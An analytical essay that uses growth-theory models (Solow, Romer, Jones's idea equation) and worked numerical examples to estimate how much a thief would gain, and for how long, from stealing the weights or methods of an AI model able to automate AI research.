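# Level effects and growth-rate effects of stealing an AI model that can automate AI research

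## Level effects and growth-rate effects in growth theory

Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why technology and income rise over decades, distinguishes between level effects and growth-rate effects. A level effect moves technology to a higher path with the same long-run growth rate as before. A growth-rate effect is a lasting increase in the rate at which technology improves, so a temporary speedup while things adjust does not count. Stealing an AI model that can do AI research could have either effect. The thief might have better technology on the day of the theft but then improve it at the old rate, which would be a level effect. Or the thief's technology might improve faster from then on, which would be a growth-rate effect.

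The thief copies the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. To use them, the thief also needs compute, the hardware on which developers train models, run them and test new ideas. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which let the same compute do more. Research automation means having AI models do the work behind that progress, such as writing code and running experiments.

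### Solow's saving example

The distinction between level effects and growth-rate effects owes much of its place in economics to a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Earlier models by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar implied that a country with spare labor could double its growth rate by doubling the share of income it saved. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that he found this implausible. In his own model, doubling the saving rate does not double the long-run growth rate.

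A higher saving rate raises growth only temporarily, because of diminishing returns. A country that saves more builds more machines per worker. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, while the larger stock of machines needs more replacement every year. Eventually the extra saving only maintains the larger stock, and from then on income per person grows at the same rate as technology.

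In the usual version of the model, output is Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) rearranges an equation of this kind so that income per person depends on A × (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)), where K/Y is the capital-output ratio. If α is one third, the exponent on K/Y is one half. In the long run, K/Y is proportional to the saving rate, so a country that raises its saving from 20% to 30% of income ends up with a capital-output ratio 1.5 times as high. Its income is then permanently about 22% higher than it would otherwise have been (1.5^0.5 ≈ 1.22), but its long-run growth rate is unchanged.

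Growth does rise on the way there. Take a country where technology improves by 2% a year, the workforce grows by 1% and 5% of the capital stock wears out annually. Income per person grows by 2% a year before the change. Afterwards it follows this path:

| Years after saving rises | Growth of income per person | Income compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | no difference yet |
| 13 | 2.5% | 12% higher |
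| 26 | 2.2% | 17% higher |
| 50 | 2.1% | 21% higher |
| Long run | 2.0% | 22% higher |

Anyone who watched only the first decade would see a country growing markedly faster and might conclude that saving had raised its long-run growth rate. In *On the mechanics of economic development*, Lucas complained that this confusion appears even in sophisticated discussions of growth. He avoided it by defining growth and level effects by how they change a whole path. A growth effect changes the growth rate along a balanced path, on which every variable grows at a constant rate. A level effect raises or lowers the whole path without changing its slope. Lucas's example was an inefficiency that reduces a country's output by 5%, which he called enormous. If the country removes it over ten years, growth is half a percentage point higher in each of those years and no higher after that.

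### The idea equation

Solow's model cannot be used to determine whether a stolen AI model speeds up technological progress, because it takes the long-run growth rate of technology, A, as given. Answering that requires a model that specifies how improvements in technology are produced.

The growth model in Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) starts from the fact that designs and instructions are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of them does not interfere with anyone else's. Any number of factories can follow the same blueprint at once, but they can't all use the same machine. Nonrival goods can still be excludable, meaning that their owner can keep others from using them. Romer's example was the code of a computer program, which an owner can protect with encryption or laws against copying. Model weights fit that description closely. Stealing them defeats the owner's protection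 but leaves the owner with a working copy.

Later work generalized Romer's rule into what growth economists call the idea production function, or here the idea equation:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Its symbols have these meanings for AI:

- A is the software level, or how much AI research work a unit of compute can yield with current algorithms, data and training methods. In models of a whole economy it is the level of technology. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises.
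- R is research effort, the total input to improving software from human researchers, AI researchers and experiments.
- δ is a constant for the overall productivity of research.
- λ is the duplication parameter. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5 the same doubling speeds progress up only 1.4 times, because some of the researchers repeat one another's work.
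- β is the difficulty parameter, which measures how fast new improvements get harder to find as software improves.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology as δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is 1, then once software is twice as good, the same research effort yields half the percentage growth that it used to. If β is 3 it yields an eighth. If β is 0, past progress leaves the growth rate alone, and a fixed team keeps improving software by the same percentage every year. (Many papers write φ for the exponent 1 − β, so that β = 0 becomes φ = 1.)

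### Romer's case and Jones's case

Romer's equation is the case β = 0 and λ = 1, so the growth rate of technology is δR. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate for as long as they all keep working. If this equation held, a thief who used a stolen model to double research effort would get a growth-rate effect.

These results all depend on the exponent of A being exactly one. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model." He chose the assumption partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were running out.

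Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model in which β is above zero. The long-run growth rate then comes out of a single condition. Let research effort grow at a steady rate n. For technology to grow at a constant rate g, the factor R^λ must rise exactly as fast as the factor A^β, since otherwise the growth rate would keep drifting up or down. R^λ rises at the rate λn and A^β rises at the rate βg. Setting the two equal gives

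g = λn/β

This formula includes the growth rate of research effort but not its amount. A one-time doubling of R therefore leaves long-run growth unchanged, but the level of technology eventually becomes 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would have been. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces the growth but can sustain it only if some outside factor, usually population growth, keeps the number of researchers rising.

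Two imaginary economies illustrate the size of the difference. In both, technology grows by 2% a year until research effort suddenly doubles and the growth rate jumps to 4%. In the first year, nobody could tell the two economies apart. Under Romer's equation, growth stays at 4%. A century later, technology is 7.4 times as advanced as it would have been without the doubling, and the gap is still widening. Under Jones's equation, with λ and β both equal to 1 and research effort growing by 2% a year, the growth rate falls back to 3% after about 20 years. After a century, technology is 1.9 times as advanced as it would have been, and that ratio never exceeds 2.

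How quickly the extra growth fades depends mostly on β. Jones calculates that if something pushes growth from its long-run rate of 1% up to 2%, it takes 14 years to fall halfway back when β = 3 and 203 years when β = 0.2. In the second case, a level effect could look like a growth-rate effect over any one lifetime.

Romer's case is also fragile. *Robustness issues and scale effects*, a lecture note by Groth (2016), describes it as a knife-edge between two very different outcomes. If research effort R is constant, the growth rate falls toward zero when β is slightly above zero, and technology reaches infinity in a finite time when β is slightly below zero. Software that does AI research makes the analysis more complicated, because better software adds to research effort, so R rises with A.

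### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Jones based his objection to Romer on the historical record. Ha and Howitt (2006) summarize and accept the objection in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, though they disagree with Jones about the remedy. Since the early 1950s, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold. Neither output per person nor total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain, had grown any faster as a result. With β = 0 and λ = 1, productivity growth should also have risen fivefold. Allowing for duplication does not fix the equation, because even at λ = 0.5 growth should have more than doubled.

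Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, moved the test from the whole economy to individual technologies. They compared each technology's growth with the research effort behind it and found that research productivity was falling sharply in nearly every case. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier version of the paper.

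The condition behind Jones's formula can be used to estimate β from such figures. When growth is steady, β/λ equals the number of times research effort doubles for each doubling of the technology. From 1971 to 2010, chip research rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about twenty times. If λ is 1, β is therefore about 4/20, or 0.2, the value Jones reports. He gives a β of about 3 for the US economy as a whole and about 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

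Moore's law is the famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but it is also the mildest case in the collection. Chip research had to grow so much because chips improved about a millionfold. Crop research grew by a similar factor for a far smaller improvement. Chicago Booth's *Economy boosting ideas are increasingly hard to find* puts the increase in research on corn and soybeans at almost 24-fold.

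These numbers are uncertain for two reasons. Data from a period of steady growth identify only the ratio of λ to β, so the β of 3 for the US economy would be 1.5 if λ were 0.5. Research effort is also hard to count, and Jones suspects that official figures miss a good deal of it, including much of the work of starting new firms. The finding that β is above zero is more secure. It appears in data on chips, crops, medicine and companies, and a miscount would have to be in the same direction in all of them to overturn it.

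### The Schumpeterian reply

Some economists accepted that Romer's model had failed but still kept β at zero. Their theory, called fully endogenous or Schumpeterian growth, holds that growth did not accelerate because a growing population makes more kinds of goods, which spreads researchers over more product lines. If Q is the number of lines, technology grows at a rate of δR/Q. If R and Q both double, each line has as many researchers as before and growth stays the same. In this theory, a larger population does not raise the growth rate, but a country that devotes a larger share of its resources to research raises it permanently. In Jones's model, the same decision has only a level effect.

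Ha and Howitt tested the two theories on US data and sided with the Schumpeterians. In semi-endogenous theory, growth depends on rising research effort, so it should weaken when that rise slows. The growth rate of research labor had fallen more than threefold since 1953, but productivity growth had not fallen with it. Research spending had stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, consistent with the steady share that Schumpeterian theory requires. These findings are a serious problem for semi-endogenous theory, though perhaps less serious than in 2006. Slow transitions can sustain growth for decades, and Jones notes that US growth has slowed since about 2003.

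The Schumpeterian account has the difficulty of needing two exact conditions, whereas Romer's needed one. Besides β = 0, the number of product lines must grow exactly in proportion to population. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, works through what happens when these conditions fail. If lines multiply more slowly than people, Romer's unwanted acceleration returns. If they multiply faster, research per line falls until long-run growth depends only on population growth, much as in the semi-endogenous model. Bloom and colleagues designed their study partly to test the Schumpeterian theory, so they looked within individual products and firms, where the theory implies β should be zero, and found it above zero there too.

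Economists still disagree about scale effects, meaning the effects of the amount of research or population on growth. According to Groth, most do not believe that scale raises the long-run growth rate, and they are more divided on whether it raises the level of income. Bond-Smith (2019), in *The Decades-Long Dispute over Scale Effects in the Theory of Economic Growth*, reads the evidence as favoring fully endogenous growth without scale effects and attributes the continuing dispute to unresolved theory. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) presents a semi-endogenous model in which more efficient research raises the long-run level of output and can matter a great deal during the transition, but does not raise the long-run growth rate.

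Luintel and Pourpourides (2022) offer a possible reconciliation in *New Results and a Model of Scale Effects on Growth*. They found no scale effects on growth in 19 developed countries between 1965 and 2016, but significant ones in 26 emerging economies between 1988 and 2016. Their explanation is that more research speeds up growth in a country far from its long-run path, and that the effect disappears as the country gets close. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence for this, because ideas cross borders and a country's growth does not depend only on its own researchers. Still, a thief who starts well behind the leading AI developers resembles the emerging economies more than the developed ones.

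The choice between the two theories matters less for a single technology such as AI software than for a whole economy. The Schumpeterian explanation relies on researchers being spread over a growing number of products. That dilution does not occur when a developer puts more and more effort into one technology, so if β were zero, the technology's progress should keep accelerating. Chip makers increased their effort in this way for forty years, yet the rate of improvement stayed constant. A β above zero is therefore the better starting assumption for software too, although its value could be closer to that of chips or to that of soybeans, which differ by a factor of about thirty.

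## What a stolen research model changes for the thief

A theft can affect the idea equation, dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β), in three ways. It raises research effort, R, if the thief uses copies of the stolen model to do research. It raises the software level, A, if the thief learns better methods than its own. It can also make R depend on A instead of on how many researchers the thief can hire, because once AI models do the research, better software gets more work out of the same chips.

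### Effort, level and rule

A boost to R speeds up the thief's progress from the first day, but it does not immediately improve the thief's own methods. The copies embody the victim's methods only as of the day of the theft, and the thief does not learn how to build such a model by running them. If β is above zero, the extra speed from a boost of fixed size also fades.

The percentage gain from a jump in A can shrink quickly. Suppose the thief's software would triple every year without the theft, roughly the pace that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, gives for language models between 2012 and 2023. With β = 1, the equation reduces to dA/dt = δR^λ, so each year's research adds the same amount to A with or without the theft. Without the theft, A goes from 1 to 3, 9 and 27 over three years. If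 stolen methods double it to 2 at the start, it goes to 4, 10 and 28 instead. The thief's software is 100% better on the first day, 33% better after a year and 4% better after three.

The advantage shrinks because the thief has skipped the easier discoveries and faces harder ones with no more researchers than before. Its software would stay twice as good only if β were zero. Stolen methods alone therefore give the thief a shrinking lead, which is less than a level effect. Doubling R permanently would have a full level effect if the copies kept pace with the rest of a growing research effort.

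The change in the rule follows from the definition of A as the AI research work that a unit of compute can yield. C units of compute then supply C × A of effort. If AI models do all the research, R = C × A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1−β+λ)

The exponent on A has risen by λ. Better software still makes the next improvement harder to find, but it now also adds to the research effort. This feedback loop could make progress accelerate on fixed hardware if λ is larger than β, but only if the thief can turn better methods into a better model. A thief who can only run the stolen weights as they are gets a one-time boost to R, which becomes C × a, where a is a constant.

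### Weights, code, secrets and data

Weights and methods therefore help the thief in different ways, a contrast that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also draw. A weight file gives the thief a capability it can use immediately, without doing any research. A stolen method gives the thief a "generative advantage," because the thief can apply it to each new generation of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had obtained this technique before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained afterward.

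| What the thief takes | Research effort (R) | Software level (A) | Does R come to depend on A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Rises with the chips available to run copies | Rises a little | Not at first, because the thief cannot yet build a successor |
| Weights and training code | Rises with the chips available to run copies | Rises a lot | Yes, if the thief has enough compute to train successors |
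| Written research secrets | Rises only if they help the thief run models it already has more cheaply | Rises a lot, if the thief can train models | Not without a model that does research |
| Training data | No direct change | Rises, if the thief can train models | Not without a model that does research |

The "if" in the rows for secrets and data matters because a training recipe is of little use to a thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though such a thief could sell it. In AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies but gain little from them because Russia has no large AI project of its own.

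The first row may hold only temporarily, because a model that can do AI research can presumably write training code too. A thief with only the weights might use the model to rebuild the missing methods and start the feedback loop after a delay. The model could also produce training data for the thief's own models, which would raise A. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes weights as the end product of a developer's entire investment, so that whoever steals them bypasses the research. The thief can use the model without that research, but has to recover at least some of it to improve the model.

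### How much the weights reveal

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post on attackers' possible motives, Dave Banerjee argues that a thief would recover little of the developer's research from the weights, which reveal the model's architecture "but not much else." He makes an exception for a model that learned its developer's secrets, for instance by training on internal documents, since the thief could then ask it about them. He also notes that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

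One reader of the post doubted the exception, arguing that developers are unlikely to put such insights into a model's training data. The same reader thought Banerjee had underrated the weights in other ways, since the architecture could contain useful ideas and the weights might reveal some of the training data.

Experiments partly support the point about data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a task. They searched public text for examples that would move the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones, then retrained the original model on the best thousand. The retrained model scored 80% on a test of sorting news stories into four topics, compared with 65% using randomly chosen text and 88% using the real training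 data. On a test with fourteen categories, the method scored only 60%, compared with 88% using the real data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the proportions of different kinds of text in a fine-tuned model's training data, with an average error of at best about 5 percentage points for one small model and 10 for another.

These results fall short of recovering a training recipe. The largest model that Morris and colleagues tested had 3 billion parameters, while the largest language models they mention have over 300 times as many. Their method needs the weights from before fine-tuning, which a thief may not have, and it assumes that the attacker already knows details of the training procedure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. But Banerjee's claim that a thief with only the weights gets a small rise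 in A seems roughly right for now.

He thinks a thief could gain a research speed-up by stealing the weights. If OpenAI were using an unreleased GPT-8 that made its AI research five times as fast, a thief running the same model could speed up its own research just as much. That would make it much easier for a country that had fallen behind to overtake the leader. He thinks a model that gave no such speed-up might not be worth stealing.

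The fivefold figure is hypothetical but not implausible. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and from this Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of its researchers. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at the evaluation group METR disagree with it. It also covers only researchers' output, and the speed of progress depends on experiments too.

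### Copies need chips

The victim speeds up its research by running the model on its own hardware, which the thief does not get with the weights. The thief's boost to R therefore depends on how many copies of the model it can run.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a rough way to count digital workers. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 480,000 Nvidia H100s for running models, enough for its GPT-5 model to produce about 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. It then divided that output by the number of tokens in a day of human work, which it estimated in two ways. Based on the speed of human thought, a day's work is about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million digital workers. Based on what GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people an hour, it is between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24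 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The median is about 15 workers per chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implies the same ratio, with 300,000 copies working at about 20 times human speed on 400,000 H100-equivalents. The match is partly coincidence, since that forecast assumes a much larger model and more advanced chips.

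A thief could not use all of its chips this way, because it also needs them for experiments and training. The *Compute Forecast* has the leading developer spend only about 6% of its compute on running AI researchers in 2027, since a larger share would leave it with plenty of labor and too little compute for experiments. At 15 workers per chip, two thieves with different amounts of hardware would have roughly these workforces:

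| Thief's total compute (H100-equivalents) | Digital workers if every chip runs copies | Digital workers if 6% of chips do |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | 7 million | 420,000 |
| 48,000 | 700,000 | 42,000 |

Ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the model, but progress need not be ten times as fast, because some copies duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.5, ten times the research effort makes progress about 3.2 times as fast. Even 42,000 copies is several times the number of people at the frontier labs, which Epoch AI roughly estimates at 10,000. But this comparison covers only tasks that the model can do, and Epoch AI stresses that current systems cannot entirely replace a human worker.

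Banerjee's fivefold figure is a ratio, so it depends on the thief's staff as well as its chips. The full speed-up carries over only if the thief has roughly as many chips per researcher as the victim. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips and a tenth of its researchers can run just as many copies of the model per researcher, so its research could speed up by the same factor, though from a lower starting speed. A thief with as many researchers as the victim but far fewer chips would get a smaller multiplier.

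### Progress that comes from outside

Even then, the multiplier applies only to research that the thief does itself. Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat models at METR, raised this point about companies that automate their own research. He imagined one that produces only 30% of the algorithmic progress it uses and takes the rest from other labs, universities and open-source projects. If this company alone automates, and its own research becomes 15 times as fast, its software improves

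0.3 × 15 + 0.7 = 5.2

times as fast as before. With Banerjee's fivefold speed-up, the result would be 2.2. A lab that produced only 10% of the progress it used would get 2.4 from the 15-fold speed-up.

Wijk did not expect this to matter much for the leading developer. He guessed that the leader is either far enough ahead to be producing most of its own progress or has close rivals that will automate research at about the same time. But he thought this might make a big difference for a lab outside the frontier that stole a model's weights. Such a lab probably relies more than the leaders do on methods that others have worked out.

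The calculation assumes that outside progress continues at its old speed, which may be too pessimistic for the thief. The victim still has the model and is using it too, so if the victim's new methods keep reaching the thief through publication, departing employees or further spying, the 0.7 grows as well. The thief also depends less on others once its own research speeds up. In the 15-fold case, its own work accounts for 4.5 of the 5.2, or 87% of its progress.

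### Forecasts in policy and research papers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Claims in policy and research papers about stealing a research model are therefore forecasts, and not all of them are about the same kind of change.

AI 2027 describes a boost to R. In its scenario, an American company's model makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and stealing the weights would speed up China's research by nearly as much, even though China has much less AI compute (about 12% of the world's total). That is plausible for a model that mostly assists human researchers, because each of them needs only a few copies, but less plausible for a model that replaces them.

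Other papers describe the theft as closing a gap. *AI Security Priorities* warns that it could erase potentially years of technological advantage. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) say that it could quickly erase the American lead over China. They put that lead at about eight months, so a theft by China could erase months of advantage rather than years. Catching up is also a level effect, a change in where the thief stands at one point in time. Fist, Khan and colleagues attribute the American lead to a roughly tenfold advantage in compute, which the theft would leave in place.

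The same authors also expect foreign adversaries to prioritize stealing any model that could fully automate AI research, because they could use it to automate the training of their own models. This would change the thief's growth rate, and some writers expect the effect to last. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a column in The Cipher Brief, argues that stolen internal models could help Chinese developers build the next generation and reach long-term parity with the United States. Long-term parity would take more than a one-time boost, unless China also closed the gap in compute.

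Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that attackers could use stolen software to build more powerful systems without first assembling a workforce of skilled human researchers, and that a leaked system could keep improving. They argue that the danger is greatest once AI agents can improve rapidly with little compute and help from only a few people with generic technical skills. They call the routes to such rapid improvement speculative and acknowledge that AI may never reach that point.

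## A fixed boost to research labor and how it fades

A thief that never finds a route to rapid self-improvement would still have a capable research assistant. In the simplest case, the thief runs the stolen model without using it to build a better one, which multiplies its research effort by m. Effort then does not depend on the software level, unlike in the closed feedback loop that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models.

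Jones considers whether better researchers could drive growth in place of more researchers, and concludes that they probably could not. Twenty years of education makes every researcher more productive, but only by a constant amount, so it raises research effort once and does not keep it growing. A stolen model of fixed quality has the same effect.

### The path after the theft

Before the theft, research effort R grows at the rate n and software improves at the steady rate λn/β. On the day of the theft, R becomes m times as large, then continues to grow at the rate n. The growth rate of software is δR^λ A^(−β), and the software level A has not changed yet, so the growth rate jumps to m^λ times its old value.

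To find out what happens next, multiply both sides of the idea equation by βA^(β−1). This gives

d(A^β)/dt = βδR^λ

The right side no longer contains A, so each day's research adds an amount to A^β that depends only on that day's effort. A^β is therefore a running total of all research done so far, adjusted for duplication. Jones uses this form to calculate the level of technology for any history of research effort.

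Without the theft, the running total would grow at the rate λn. After t years, a share e^(−λnt) of it would date from before the theft, and the rest would be newer. The boost makes the newer part m^λ times as large and leaves the older part alone, so

(A with the boost / A without it)^β = m^λ − (m^λ − 1)e^(−λnt)

The right side starts at 1 and approaches m^λ as the older research becomes a negligible part of the total. Software therefore ends up m^(λ/β) times as good as it would have been. The growth rate at any moment is λn/β × m^λ divided by the right side, so it falls from its initial peak back to λn/β.

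In the long run, the theft puts the thief's software ln(m)/n years further ahead than it would otherwise have been. Software growing at a rate of λn/β takes that long to become m^(λ/β) times as good. The number of years does not depend on λ or β. The theft immediately gives the thief the research effort it would have reached anyway after ln(m)/n years of growth.

### A worked example

Let λ = 0.7, β = 1, n = 0.5 a year and m = 5. These are continuous growth rates, so a rate of 0.5 means that research effort becomes e^0.5, or 1.65, times as large each year. Software improves at a rate of 0.35, or 42% a year, before the theft. Five times the effort makes progress 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times as fast. (Banerjee's hypothetical fivefold speed-up would take about ten times the effort at this value of λ.)

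| Years after the theft | Growth rate of software | Software compared with no theft | Years of normal progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | the same | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.6 times as good | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.4 times | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.7 times | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 3.0 times | 3.2 |
| Long run | 0.35 | 3.1 times | 3.2 |

These figures are easy to check because, with β = 1, the running total is A itself. If A is 1 on the day of the theft, research without the stolen model would add 0.42, 0.59 and 0.84 over the next three years, taking A to 2.86. With the model, each year would add 3.09 times as much, taking A to 6.73. Dividing 6.73 by 2.86 gives the 2.4 in the table.

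Jones also derives a formula for the time the growth rate takes to fall halfway back to normal. That time is about ten months in this example, but ranges from years to centuries in his examples for a whole economy. His examples fix the long-run growth rate at 1%, so a low β implies slow growth in research effort. When n is known instead, the formula becomes ln(1 + m^(−λ))/(λn) and β drops out. The boost fades quickly here because research effort is growing quickly, so the research done before the theft is soon a small part of the total.

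The thief eventually gains 3.2 years regardless of how much research is duplicated, but duplication changes the timing. At λ = 1, growth starts at five times its old rate and falls halfway back in a little over four months. At λ = 0.35, it starts at 1.8 times the old rate and takes more than two and a half years to fall halfway back.

The return to the old rate is smooth under this equation, but not in every model with β above zero. Le Van and colleagues show that declining research productivity can make innovation rise and fall in cycles under some conditions.

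### How many years a boost is worth

The n of 0.5 in the example is low compared with recent growth at the leading developers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.86 a year for research labor, with a range from 0.64 to 1.15, based on staff numbers at frontier labs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that total research effort triples every year, which is a rate of 1.1. The faster a thief's effort is growing already, the less time a given boost saves:

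| Multiplier m | Years gained at n = 0.5 | At n = 0.86 | At n = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The first three multipliers match reported productivity gains that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at roughly 4 times with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues think the Anthropic estimate is very likely too high.

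Even accurate figures of this kind would overstate m, because research effort also includes experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor had a constant weight of one third in research effort, making researchers five times as productive would multiply effort by only 1.7. The gain at n = 0.5 would then be 1.1 years instead of 3.2.

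These are years of the thief's own normal progress, and a thief that expands more slowly than the frontier labs would gain more years. If its effort did not grow, the gain would have no limit. In that case, the boost would let it reach every later software level in about a third of the time, although its software's growth rate would slow toward zero with or without the stolen model.

Time is also a more reliable measure of the gain than the software level because, as Tadepalli points out, the technology level in the idea equation has no natural units. Someone who measured software by the square of A would find half the value of β and a final gain of 9.5 times instead of 3.1, but the gain in years would still be 3.2.

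The same formula gives very different results for a whole economy. Jones calculates that if the number of researchers in the world tripled as China, India and other countries developed, income per person would eventually be about 1.44 times as high. With a labor force growing by 1% a year, that gain equals 110 years of long-run growth. For an AI developer whose effort was already growing at 0.86 a year, tripling that effort would equal about 15 months of growth.

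Level effects can still account for most observed growth. Jones roughly estimates that more than 80% of US growth in income per person since the 1950s came from changes with only level effects, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people doing research. Population growth, the only lasting source of growth in his model, contributed about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth.

### Copies that add to the workforce

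Multiplying effort by a constant m assumes that the model's contribution grows in proportion to the rest of the thief's research. This is reasonable for an assistant that every researcher uses, as long as the thief buys chips as fast as it hires. The assumption fails for a thief with a fixed stock of chips, which can run only a fixed number of copies of the model. Those copies add a constant amount to research effort, so their share of the total shrinks as the rest grows.

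In Tadepalli's model, total research effort is the sum of human and AI labor if the share of research tasks AI can do is at least as large as its share of the total labor supply. For example, if the copies can do as much work as four times the human staff, they supply 80% of the labor, so they must be able to do at least 80% of the tasks. Below that threshold, total research effort is less than the sum.

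Suppose the thief passes this threshold and its copies of the model start out doing four times as much work as its existing researchers, so effort is five times as high on the first day, as in the worked example. The multiplier is 1 + 4e^(−nt), which falls to 3.4 after one year, 1.9 after three and 1.3 after five.

The thief's software is furthest ahead after about two and a half years, when it is 1.7 times as good as it would have been without the theft. From then on, it improves more slowly than it otherwise would have. After five years its growth rate is 0.28, compared with 0.35 without the theft, because the thief has already made the discoveries its researchers would otherwise be making then. It keeps those discoveries, but they become a smaller and smaller part of the total. After ten years, its software is only 14% better than it would have been.

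### A model the thief would have built anyway

The boost is also temporary if the thief was about to build an equally good model itself. If that would have taken T months, the theft adds research effort only during those T months.

Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by about eight months, which is a plausible value for T. With the other numbers unchanged, the thief's software is 43% better at the end of those eight months than it would have been. Without the theft, the thief would have taken about four and a half months to reach that level after getting its own model, because that model would also have sped up its research.

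The extra research from those eight months is a fixed amount in a total that keeps growing, so the percentage gain shrinks toward zero. It shrinks faster than in the case of added labor, because the thief's own model would have multiplied all the research that came later. The table compares all three cases, each of which starts with five times the effort:

| Years after the theft | Stolen model multiplies effort for good | Stolen model adds a fixed workforce | Thief would have had an equal model after eight months |
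|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% better | 50% better | 31% better |
| 3 | 136% | 68% | 9% |
| 5 | 172% | 51% | 4% |
| 10 | 202% | 14% | under 1% |
| Long run | 209% | 0% | 0% |

A close rival and an outsider could therefore steal the same file and benefit very differently. The last column applies to a developer a few months behind the leader. An organization that could never have built such a model falls under one of the other two, depending on whether it can keep adding chips. Its gains could last much longer, but they would start from a lower level of software.

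### The same boost in Romer's case

With β = 0, as in Romer's equation, the growth rate of software is δR^λ, and earlier progress does not slow it down. Suppose a thief's research effort was constant before the theft and its software was improving at 0.35 a year. Multiplying its effort by five raises the growth rate to 1.08, where it stays. After three years, its software is about nine times as good as it would have been, and after ten years about 1,500 times.

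The temporary boost also has a lasting effect in this case. If the same thief would have built its own model after eight months, its software permanently stays 1.6 times as good as it would have been without the theft. When β is zero, a change that would otherwise fade has a full level effect, and a change that would otherwise have a level effect has a growth-rate effect.

The historical evidence that Jones (1995) used to reject models like Romer's supports a positive β. The record for AI software is shorter but looks similar. Cunningham and colleagues describe past algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, and they assume that software and research effort both grew about threefold a year. With β = 0 and λ = 0.7, tripling effort every year would have more than doubled the growth rate of software every year.

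Their figures are rough. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on model scale and which parts of training they cover, and information about the compute used for models released since 2024 is poor. But a growth rate that doubled every year would be hard to miss even in these data.

A small positive β could still make Romer's equation a good approximation for a while. Groth suspects that, in growth models generally, β usually has to be closer to zero for this than the evidence supports. For a thief with constant research effort, the boosted growth rate of 1.08 would halve in about 11 months if β were 1. Even if β were 0.2, the value for computer chips and the lowest that Bloom and colleagues found, the growth rate would halve in less than five years.

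## When the stolen model helps build better models

With β above zero, the boost from a stolen model of fixed quality fades. But a thief may be able to turn research results into a better model and then use that model for research. The thief's workforce then grows as its software improves, even if it hires nobody and buys no chips.

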